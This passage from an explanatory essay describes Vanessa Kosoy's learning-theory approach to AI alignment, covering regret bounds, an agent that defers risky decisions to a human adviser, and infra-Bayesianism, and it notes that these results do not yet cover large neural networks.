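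Vanessa Kosoy, whose early paper got very mixed reviews from Open Philanthropy's panel, bases her research programme on learning theory instead of logic. She looks for bounds on an agent's *regret*, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it could have got with the best available policy. Ordinary regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, which the dam computer can't always do. In one of her designs, the agent hands over risky decisions to a human adviser until it has learned which actions are safe.

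She and Alexander Appel also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent may know only that the chance of a flood is between 1% and 5%, and it chooses the action whose worst case over that range is best.

Learning theory is closer to modern AI than Peano arithmetic is, so the objection that the theory concerns the wrong kind of system is weaker against Kosoy's work than against the early tiling papers. But a regret bound for an idealised learner doesn't yet apply to a large neural network, and nobody has a proof that covers such a network while it helps design its successor.
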